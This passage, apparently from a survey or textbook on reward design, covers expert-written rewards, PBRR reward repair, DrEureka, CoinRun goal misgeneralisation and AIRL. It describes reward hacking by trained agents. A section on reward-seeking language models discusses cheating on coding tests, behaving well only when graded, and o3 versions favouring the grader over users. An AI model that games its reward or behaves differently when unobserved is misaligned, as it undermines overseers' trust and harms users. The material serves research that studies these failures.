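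They removed rewards that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196, and trained ten agents on each with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of every action. They ranked the rewards by the total number of steps the agents spent fed during training. They then changed either the discount factor or the *learning rate*, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again.

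They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, τ was 0.07. Ignoring ties, any two rewards were ranked in the same order under both settings only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The other changes of discount factor gave 0.04 and 0.12, and the change of learning rate gave 0.11.

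Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 expert-written rewards. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, except for PPO and A2C, which have similar designs and had a correlation of 0.25. With only 107 rewards, most of these correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Low correlations under a new learning rate or algorithm mostly reflect how well a reward guides a given learner, rather than whether it expresses the right goal. Unlike a new discount factor, these changes cannot alter which behaviour is best under a reward. They affect only how quickly the agent learns, or whether it learns at all, and the score counts every step of training.

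A reward that gave 0.5 whenever the agent was fed and −0.05 whenever it was hungry, ignoring thirst, held up better than most across discount factors. This is the true objective (1 for each fed step, 0 otherwise) on a different scale, which does not change the best behaviour because every episode lasts 200 steps. The reward ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99. When Booth and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times at 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first there. It did worse than another reward at the higher learning rate. With PPO and A2C, the true objective in its original form ranked first. In this small world, rewarding only the outcome was often safer than adding hints tuned to one learner.

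### What experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Of the final rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

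One participant set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these and 1 for being neither. In the worst layout the food is nine steps from the water, and the chance of arriving without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A thirsty agent cannot eat and loses 0.05 on every step back to the water. The agent earns more by staying at the water, where it collects about 0.5 a step but never eats. Most participants had judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

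Booth and colleagues checked whether participants had tuned their rewards to one learner by retraining agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a final reward as overfitted if an earlier one by the same person did much better with at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted. With DDQN, one person's earlier reward led to a total score of 138,092, compared with 1,031 for their final one. The test is strict because a poor result with one algorithm is enough to fail it, and the share fell to 46% when they averaged over all three.

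In the study, 97% of participants added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn without them. The study covers only one small task and an hour of work, but in a separate survey, 22 of 24 practitioners said they had used trial and error on their most recent reward.

### Keeping the hand-written reward and learning a correction

If designers can write most of a reward but miss some exploits, they could keep what they have written and learn only the missing part. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this with a method called preference-based reward repair (PBRR). It adds a neural network g to the hand-written proxy:

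R̂(s, a, s′) = R_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g starts at zero. PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A judge compares runs of the two policies and picks the better run in each pair. PBRR then refits g to all the judgements so far and repeats the cycle with a new policy trained on the corrected reward.

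The method assumes that the judge is more likely to choose a run τ₁ over a run τ₂ the higher its total reward:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(τ₂) − R̂(τ₁))).

Fitting g to the choices alone leaves too much freedom, because g can reverse a wrong ranking either by raising the better run or by lowering the worse one. PBRR therefore minimises three terms:

loss = error in predicting the choices + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs the proxy ranked correctly + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs it ranked wrongly.

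The second term penalizes changes where the proxy was already right. The third penalizes changes to the preferred run's score, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the other run. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the proxy's ranking matches more of the judgements.

Suppose the proxy scores four routes, A to D, at 4, 3, 2 and 1, but B is actually the best. The first policy takes A, the reference policy takes C, and the judge prefers C. Lowering A below 2 makes B the top route, so one comparison is enough. Raising C above 4 instead would have taught the agent to copy the reference policy. But if D were the best route and B the second best, the method would stop at B, because the judge would prefer B to C and the proxy would already score B higher.

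### The repaired reward against its rivals

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and on a gridworld in which an agent should water tomatoes. In the gridworld, the proxy also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For glucose, they reversed Pan and colleagues' setup, making cost the proxy and health risk the true objective. A computer made the judgements by applying the true reward with some random error, so the results do not show how well the method works with people. Doubling the random error reduced PBRR's performance in the gridworld.

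Agents trained on the proxy alone hacked it in all four environments. PBRR's agents outperformed the reference policy in all four. They also beat agents that optimised the original proxy with a penalty like the one Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, even though the researchers had used the true reward to tune that penalty.

Learning a reward from scratch needed more judgements and gave less stable results. In the gridworld, after 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave the agent credit each time it entered a square with a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato. The model had learned that runs with more visits were better, but not that the true reward counts only the first visit. With nine runs of each method, PBRR did significantly better than every rival at some stage in all the environments except traffic, where learning from scratch could match it. No rival did significantly better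 than PBRR at any point after the judgements began.

Adding a learned correction to a proxy reward was not enough by itself. Another group's method, developed at about the same time, also added one, but it chose comparisons by the model's uncertainty, and its agent kept going to the sprinkler. That behaviour was never compared with anything very different, so the method never learned that other parts of the grid were better. PBRR compared the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well.

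The advantage of combining the two kinds of reward also depends on the hand-written proxy being roughly right. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a random neural network in the gridworld, PBRR no longer came close to the best possible behaviour. They conclude that learning from scratch is probably better in that case.

The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them with different random seeds. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators, the new policies performed close to the best possible. When the researchers trained policies for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator. This is probably because longer training led to treatments unlike any the judge had compared, and neither the proxy nor the correction was reliable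 for those treatments.

The researchers advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. This fits the repaired reward to learners of a particular strength, much as trial and error does with a hand-written reward. They used PPO throughout and did not retrain with larger networks, the change that had exposed most of the faults in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

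## Domain randomisation: a walking robot and a moved coin

Pan and colleagues trained and tested their traffic, insulin and pandemic agents in the same simulators. Robot engineers also train in simulation, because a simulated robot can fall over repeatedly without damage, but they must then copy the policy onto a real robot whose motors, weight and footing differ from the simulated ones. To prepare the policy for these differences, they often use *domain randomisation*, which means training it across many randomly varied versions of the simulator.

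The reward is the same in every version, and the robot usually stops learning once it is on real ground, so domain randomisation mainly tests policy transfer. The reward still matters, because one that works well in simulation can produce movements that real motors cannot sustain. Even an agent trained on a correct reward can pursue the wrong goal in a new setting.

### Training across many kinds of physics

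Engineers start by listing the physical parameters that the simulator may have wrong, such as the friction of the floor, the robot's mass and the strength of its motors. They give each parameter a range. At the start of a practice run, the simulator draws a value from every range, and the robot practises under those conditions. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the draws:

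π* = argmax over π of E[ G(π; p) ], with p drawn from P.

Here p is one set of physical parameters, P is the distribution the engineers chose, and G(π; p) is the policy's return in a simulator with those parameters. The parameters change the dynamics but not the reward function.

Suppose a robot can take long or short strides. On a dry floor, long strides earn 10 and short strides earn 8. On a wet floor, long strides end in a fall and earn −5, while short strides earn 7. A robot that trains only on dry floors learns long strides. If half the training floors are wet, long strides average 2.5 and short strides 7.5, so the robot learns short strides from the same reward. If only 5% are wet, long strides average 9.25 and short strides 7.95, so it learns long strides.

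The ranges therefore strongly affect what the robot learns. If they are too narrow, they may not include the real floor. Making them too wide forces the robot to cope with conditions it will never meet, and training may then produce a clumsy compromise or fail.

### A reward program for a four-legged robot

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write the reward and choose the randomisation ranges. Their main test used the Unitree Go1, a small commercial four-legged robot with 12 joints, which had to walk forward at 2 metres per second.

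DrEureka generates its reward by building on an earlier method called Eureka. In Eureka, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward programs. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program, and a fixed metric scores each policy on the task. GPT-4 receives these scores and training statistics, such as the values of the separate reward terms, and writes another batch. After several rounds, the search returns the program whose policy scored highest. DrEureka also instructs GPT-4 to include safety terms, such as terms for stability and smooth movement.

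To choose the ranges, Ma and colleagues took the policy trained on the winning reward under the simulator's default physics. They changed one parameter at a time and used the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeded as that parameter's limits. GPT-4 then decided which parameters to vary and picked a range for each within its limits. It chose the lower half of the range for bounciness, explaining that the task did not involve bouncing, and a small range for gravity to imitate gentle slopes. Because each parameter was tested alone, the limits do not guarantee that the policy can handle, say, a slippery floor and weak motors together.

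GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained new policies on each set with the same reward. This was a small test of reward transfer, because the search had chosen the reward under default physics and the new policies trained under different physics. The researchers then copied the policies onto the real robot and measured how fast and how far it walked along a five-metre track under each one.

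The real robot never had to compute the reward. During training, the simulator supplies the reward program with exact speeds and forces, which would be difficult to measure in an ordinary room. The finished policy uses only the robot's own sensors.

### Why a simulator favours rewards that omit motor limits

Eureka assumes that the robot will work in the simulator where it trained. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by driving the motors too hard or moving unnaturally. A reward with a penalty on motor torque, the turning force at the joints, discourages these movements, so it tends to produce a lower score.

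Suppose GPT-4 writes two reward programs. The first rewards the robot for staying close to 2 metres per second, and the second also subtracts a small amount for high torque. In simulation, the policy trained on the first program reaches 1.95 metres per second with violent, jerky steps, and the policy trained on the second reaches 1.85 with gentle ones. If the task score counts only speed, the search keeps the first program and GPT-4 builds on it in the next round. On the real robot, the violent steps might trip the circuit that protects the motors.

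In Lavaland, Alice left lava out of her reward because she did not think of it. Here, the search can discard a safety term that the language model did include, because the task score is itself an explicit proxy that leaves out wear, overheating and everything else that has no consequence in simulation.

Engineers could add a torque penalty after the search, but Ma and colleagues warn that a penalty that outweighs the other reward terms can make the robot too cautious. If engineers ask for safety terms from the start, the search can adjust their weights together with the rest of the reward.

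### Separating the reward from the randomisation

The real-world results show the effects of changing the reward and the randomisation separately. In the table, figures after ± are standard deviations, and "tested limits" are those obtained by trying out the first policy.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety terms (Eureka) | None | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
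| GPT-4, with safety terms | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| GPT-4, with safety terms | GPT-4's ranges, chosen without any limits | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |
| GPT-4, with safety terms | Random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4, with safety terms | Human engineers' ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| GPT-4, with safety terms | The full tested limits | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
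| GPT-4, with safety terms | GPT-4's ranges within the tested limits, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Human engineers' | Human engineers' ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |

In the first two rows, which used no randomisation, the robot did not walk with the Eureka reward but walked at 1.21 metres per second with the reward that included safety terms. The two rewards came from separate searches, so they may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a reward can help a policy transfer by keeping the robot to movements that the simulator models well.

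The next five rows keep the reward with safety terms and change only the randomisation ranges. Average speed varies from 0.09 to 1.66 metres per second, so badly chosen ranges can be far worse than no randomisation. The 0.09 figure is an average over 16 policies. The researchers counted 15 of them as zero because they moved in jerky and dangerous ways, many triggering the motor protection immediately. The remaining policy must have walked at about 16 × 0.09, or 1.4 metres per second.

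Ma and colleagues found the same dependence on the limits with the cross-entropy method, a standard search algorithm that adjusted the ranges after trials on the real robot. The robot reached 1.46 metres per second when the search started from samples within the tested limits and 0.00 when it started without them. When the full limits were used for training, the friction range was so wide that the robot learned to use more force than it needed.

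DrEureka reports that its policies walked 34% faster than the human engineers' across several real surfaces, but that comparison changes both the reward and the randomisation ranges. When both rewards were used with the human engineers' ranges, the robot walked at 1.35 metres per second with GPT-4's reward and 1.32 with the human one. Nearly all of the advantage therefore seems to come from the randomisation. The human reward was also used for a harder task, since it trained a policy for a series of speeds and the test used only one of them.

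Choosing the best of several policies after trying them on the robot can make a method look better than it is. The best of the 16 sets of ranges gave 1.83 metres per second, but nobody could have identified it in simulation, because each policy had trained on different physics. The gap was larger in a second task, where a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as it could. The best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians, about one and a half full turns, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The policies averaged 4.67 radians and held the cube for an average of 16.3 seconds, while the human design's policy never dropped it.

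Randomisation can even help with physics that the simulator does not model. Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator could not reproduce a soft, bouncy ball. The robot stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. They attribute the lower simulated figure to the wide range of disturbances in training. A loose strap tied the real robot to a person next to it, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

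All of these rewards are explicit, so the study cannot show whether they transfer better than learned ones. A learned reward that scores camera images would face the added problem that simulated images look different from real ones.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The Go1 that failed to walk had learned from an incomplete reward. An agent can also fail in a new setting when its reward is correct, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward in the game.

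The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or because the agent makes progress towards it more often.

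This is the same ambiguity that makes rewards hard to infer from demonstrations. A person who watched only the training levels could not tell whether the player was trying to reach the coin or the wall, and a reward model fitted to those levels could end up rewarding either. CoinRun's hand-written reward is still correct when the coin moves, even though the policy trained on it fails. The designers can therefore move the coins, train again on the same reward and get an agent that goes to the coin.

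Langosco and colleagues plotted their success rates but did not give exact figures. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same number of levels and training steps. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

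Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a hypothetical agent that acts as if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so they may have been slightly attracted to it. Whether or not they were, a success rate alone would badly overstate how well they had learned the goal.

### Two learned substitutes for one rule

The agents in this experiment had two learned parts: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current state and so helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

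They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The rule rewarded reaching the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

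An agent trained with an explicit reward can therefore still rely on learned approximations. If it uses the reward only during training, its behaviour afterwards depends entirely on what its networks learned from that reward.

Two other experiments produced the same kind of failure without a fixed position. In one, the agent earned points for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

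In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Calling this a mistake assumes the designer cared more about shape than colour. The rule "reach the yellow line" doesn't cover either object, so someone would have to extend the reward as well as the policy.

### Telling a wrong goal from a bad reward

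If an agent does something unwanted in a new setting, its score on the training reward helps identify the cause. An agent that runs past the coin scores 0, so the reward correctly marks the run as a failure. In Lavaland's sensor failure, the robot that drives into lava collects the full reward, so the reward is wrong. This check works only if designers can trust that the reward still means what they think it means. A low score from a learned reward model might mean that the agent has the wrong goal, or that the model has scored an unfamiliar scene incorrectly. An explicit reward over exact state avoids the second possibility.

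A low score can also mean that the agent has lost its skills. To separate that from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment. The path might come from an *agent* pursuing some reward R, or from a *device* following a fixed rule d without any goal:

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

The weights η give the prior probability of each reward or rule. The path counts as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward but the agent explanation is more probable.

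The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent had produced a path that went directly to the goal's former location, and 6.7% for a path that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route. They wrote the procedures that generated these paths, so the test shows that the definition can separate clear cases. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

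### Moving a few coins during training

Since the coin's fixed position caused the ambiguity, the obvious remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

Surprisingly, 2% is enough. If an agent that always runs right picks up 59% of randomly placed coins, as in the later replication, it misses 41%. With random coins in 2% of levels, it misses 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of all coins, and its average reward falls from 10 to about 9.92. Going to the coin therefore gains less than 0.1 points per level on average. But it loses no reward in the other levels, and 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels in which running right can fail.

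*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) used a different kind of variation in its own replication, placing the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. The resulting agent also collected coins elsewhere in the level, so the training positions did not have to cover every test position.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. The agent had to find cheese, which at first was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers let the cheese appear within a region around that corner in training, the agent got better at finding it elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner brings the agent close to the cheese anyway, so it loses little time.

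Variety therefore helps if it separates the intended goal from other goals the agent might learn. The 100,000 original CoinRun levels varied in layout and enemies, which taught the agents robust skills, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Varying friction and mass would not have changed that. Designers have to suspect a particular wrong goal before they know what to vary. Collecting demonstrations from several environments is a similar remedy for reward learning.

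*CoinRun* tested a remedy in which an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trained on the usual levels, then continued to learn in levels with moved coins without receiving any reward information there. The paper reports that ACE learned to go for the coin. The method still requires access to the new setting before the agent has to perform in it.

### When varied training favours seeking reward

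Moving the coin in CoinRun separates it from the wall but not from the reward. No change to a training environment can separate the behaviour that earns reward from the reward itself. This hardly matters in CoinRun, because a game-playing network has no concept of reward. It matters more for a language model, which can reason about how a program or another model will grade its answer.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines *reward-seeking* as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and then acting on it. Reward hacking is different because it doesn't require a concept of reward, and the boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without having one. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could cheat on a coding task by writing in the expected test answers, but holds back only because a grader would probably notice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026),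 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the CoinRun agent as a famous example of the wider problem of models producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

Training can spread a habit that the reward never mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

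change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z measures how strongly an output shows some trait and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Take four equally likely outputs, the first two of which show the trait. If training multiplies their probabilities by 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.05, the average of w is 1, and the share of outputs with the trait rises from 50% to 55%. In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait correlated with quality became more common, a negatively correlated one became rarer, and a trait that no action showed could not change. Running right in CoinRun spread in much the same way.

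In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors developed a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training methods and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

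A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates, split evenly across environments. A habit that works in only one environment is practised in 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 updates if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward, can gain from all 1,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a separate toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. When the starting probability of reward-seeking and the variety needed for it to dominate are plotted on logarithmic scales, they form roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

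Moving the coins during training removes a wrong goal that depends on their position, but broad variety may strengthen a goal that depends on the grader, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model could do well in a new setting if it expects a correct reward there. If the reward has a flaw, the model has a reason to look for it. If the model expects no grading, its good behaviour in training may be little help in predicting what it will do.

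The evidence from large language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) taught four versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another, then checked whose wishes the models followed. The versions came from early to late stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and the later ones sided more with the grader. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both studies compared models with less and more reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the effect of more varied training.

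## A moved maze wall and a disabled robot: rewards learned from demonstrations

CoinRun's designers already had a correct reward, so they could train a new agent. Designers who have only recordings of a skilled player must first infer the reward from them.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified when a reward inferred from demonstrations in one environment should still work after the dynamics change. They tested their method by moving a wall in a simulated maze and disabling two legs of a simulated robot.

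### Why many rewards fit the same expert

Researchers expected rewards learned through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to still work after changes such as a moved wall. If an expert walked round the left end of the wall and that side is later blocked, a policy copied from the expert still goes left, but a new agent trained with a reward for reaching the exit would learn to go round the right end. They also hoped to use IRL for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as socially acceptable behaviour.

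But many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and how many depends on the expert. Most of the methods in this section assume that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, and that worse errors are rarer:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s. An expert of this kind reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how costly it is. Skalse and colleagues prove that perfect demonstrations leave a wider range of rewards possible.

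Imperfect experts still leave potential shaping undetermined. Over a whole run, the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the run starts and not on what the agent does, so every policy's return shifts equally. The best policy stays the best, and no demonstration can reveal Φ. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which shows that these are the only terms one can add without risking a change in the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

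### Swapping the exits

Shaping does no harm under new dynamics if each term uses the state where the agent actually lands. But many learned rewards take only the current state and the action as input. Such a reward has to store the shaping term under the action:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the state to which the action led during training. The reward now contains a record of the old dynamics.

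Suppose a robot stands at A. The left door leads to B, where it collects 10 and the run ends. The right door leads to C, where the run ends with nothing. Let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be the best total reward available from each state, so Φ(B) = 10, Φ(C) = 0 and Φ(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going through a door earns nothing in itself, so the stored rewards are

left: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0

right: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9.

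The stored reward at B is 10 − 10 = 0, because the shaped reward for choosing the door already includes the 10. A new agent trained on these rewards in the same building correctly goes left.

Now builders swap the exits, so the left door leads to C and the right door leads to B. The stored rewards are still 0 for left and −9 for right, and reaching B still earns no extra reward. The new agent goes left and reaches C. If an engineer recomputed the shaping from the states the doors now lead to, left would get −9 and right would get 0, and the agent would go right and reach B.

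### How adversarial IRL separates the goal from the route

The method of Fu and colleagues, adversarial IRL or AIRL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The current policy acts in the environment, and the classifier learns to tell its steps from the expert's. The classifier's output then becomes the reward, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on it, and the cycle repeats. The classifier has the form

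D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The policy therefore looks for steps with a high f while keeping its choices varied.

Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can't tell them apart, so D is ½ everywhere. This requires exp(f) = π(a|s), which makes f the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. An unrestricted f therefore in effect rewards copying the expert. In the example with the doors, the expert goes left with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁰), or about 99.99%, so f is almost exactly 0 for left and −9 for right. These are the same rewards that failed after the swap.

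Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state and serves as the reward, while h captures the shaping. The engineer discards h after training. In the door example, g can be 10 at B and 0 elsewhere, with h equal to 9, 10 and 0 at A, B and C. The sum still gives 0 for left and −9 for right, so it fits the demonstrations just as well. But an agent trained on g alone goes to B through whichever door leads there.

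### What the two theorems require

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. They prove two theorems for tasks where the true reward depends only on the state. First, a state-only reward that gives the right policy in the training environment is disentangled for all dynamics, if that environment meets a condition described below. Second, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. They also show that g equals the true reward plus a constant if actions have predictable results and training reaches its optimum.

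The condition, *decomposability*, requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. A robot that can either wait or move meets the condition, because each room is then linked to its neighbours.

A chessboard does not meet this condition if the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, because every move takes it to a square of the other colour. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward could add 0.9 to every black square and subtract 1 from every white one. In training, the bonus on a black square offsets the discounted penalty on the next white square, so the best policy does not change. If the new environment allows waiting, the agent can stay on a black square and collect the 0.9 bonus at every step.

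The leftover constant is harmless if every run lasts equally long, but if run lengths vary, a positive constant gives an agent a reason to prolong a run it could finish.

A state-only reward also cannot penalize actions directly, so it would be hard to express the torque penalties that discouraged violent movements in the four-legged Go1. Restricting a reward to states helps it transfer to new dynamics but can lower performance on the original task. Fu and colleagues gave their method 50 demonstrations of a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and tested it without changing the environment. The policy scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert.

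Without such a restriction, the data may say nothing at all about the new environment. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend on the next state, and let τ₁ be the training dynamics, τ₂ the new dynamics and L any function of state and action. For any true reward R₁, they show that some other reward R₂ gives every action the same expected reward as R₁ under τ₁, and yet

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a), with S′ drawn from τ₂(s, a),

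for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. Since L can be anything, the learned reward can take any value wherever the dynamics have changed.

For example, a faulty lift takes the delivery robot to the first or second floor with equal probability during training, and the true reward is 0 either way. A reward of +100 for the first floor and −100 for the second also averages 0, so it fits the same behaviour. After a repair, the lift always goes to the first floor, and the wrong reward gives 100 per ride. With another number in place of 100, it could give any other value.

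The two results are compatible because a reward that ignores the next state cannot be redistributed in this way. Before seeing any demonstrations, the designer assumes that the reward does not depend on the next state. To that extent, a learned reward that transfers contains a hand-made part, much like the list of terrain features in Lavaland.

### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first checked the theory on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where leaving one state earned 1 point. The state-only version of their method recovered this reward. When they replaced the dynamics, a policy trained on the recovered reward did as well as possible, while one trained on the state-action version's reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

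In the maze, a point had to get past a wall to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during training and on the right in the test. The researchers froze each learned reward and used it to train new policies in the changed maze. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently got the point to the goal. The state-action rewards led it towards the old path, which the wall now blocked, and a policy copied from the training maze failed in the same way.

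In the second test, Fu and colleagues changed the robot's body. The expert was a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked.

| What the researchers transferred | Average score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward, new policy | 130.3 |
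| State-only reward from an older IRL method, new policy | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the older method, new policy | −44.8 |
| Imitation policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The expert had run sideways, so the new policy was not simply copying it. The imitation policy, which had been nearly optimal on the healthy ant, did not move forwards.

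The older method compares whole runs instead of single steps, and it performed poorly even on the healthy ant. It failed with a state-only reward, which shows that restricting the reward to states is not enough when the learning fails.

The hand-written reward, which was also used to measure success, transferred better than any learned one and scored more than twice as much as AIRL's. Learning the reward from demonstrations therefore lost 185 points, in a task where the goal, "run forwards", is easy to write down. Each score is an average of only five runs.

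### Rewards that forget what bad behaviour looks like

Other researchers have had trouble getting AIRL's rewards to transfer. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* tested several adversarial methods on four simulated robots while varying gravity from about half to nearly twice its normal strength. New policies failed to learn from the older methods' rewards, including AIRL's state-only reward.

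The researchers also checked how often the learned and true rewards agreed on which of two successive versions of a new policy was better as it trained. For state-only AIRL, the two rewards agreed in 29% to 61% of cases, depending on the robot, compared with about 50% for guessing.

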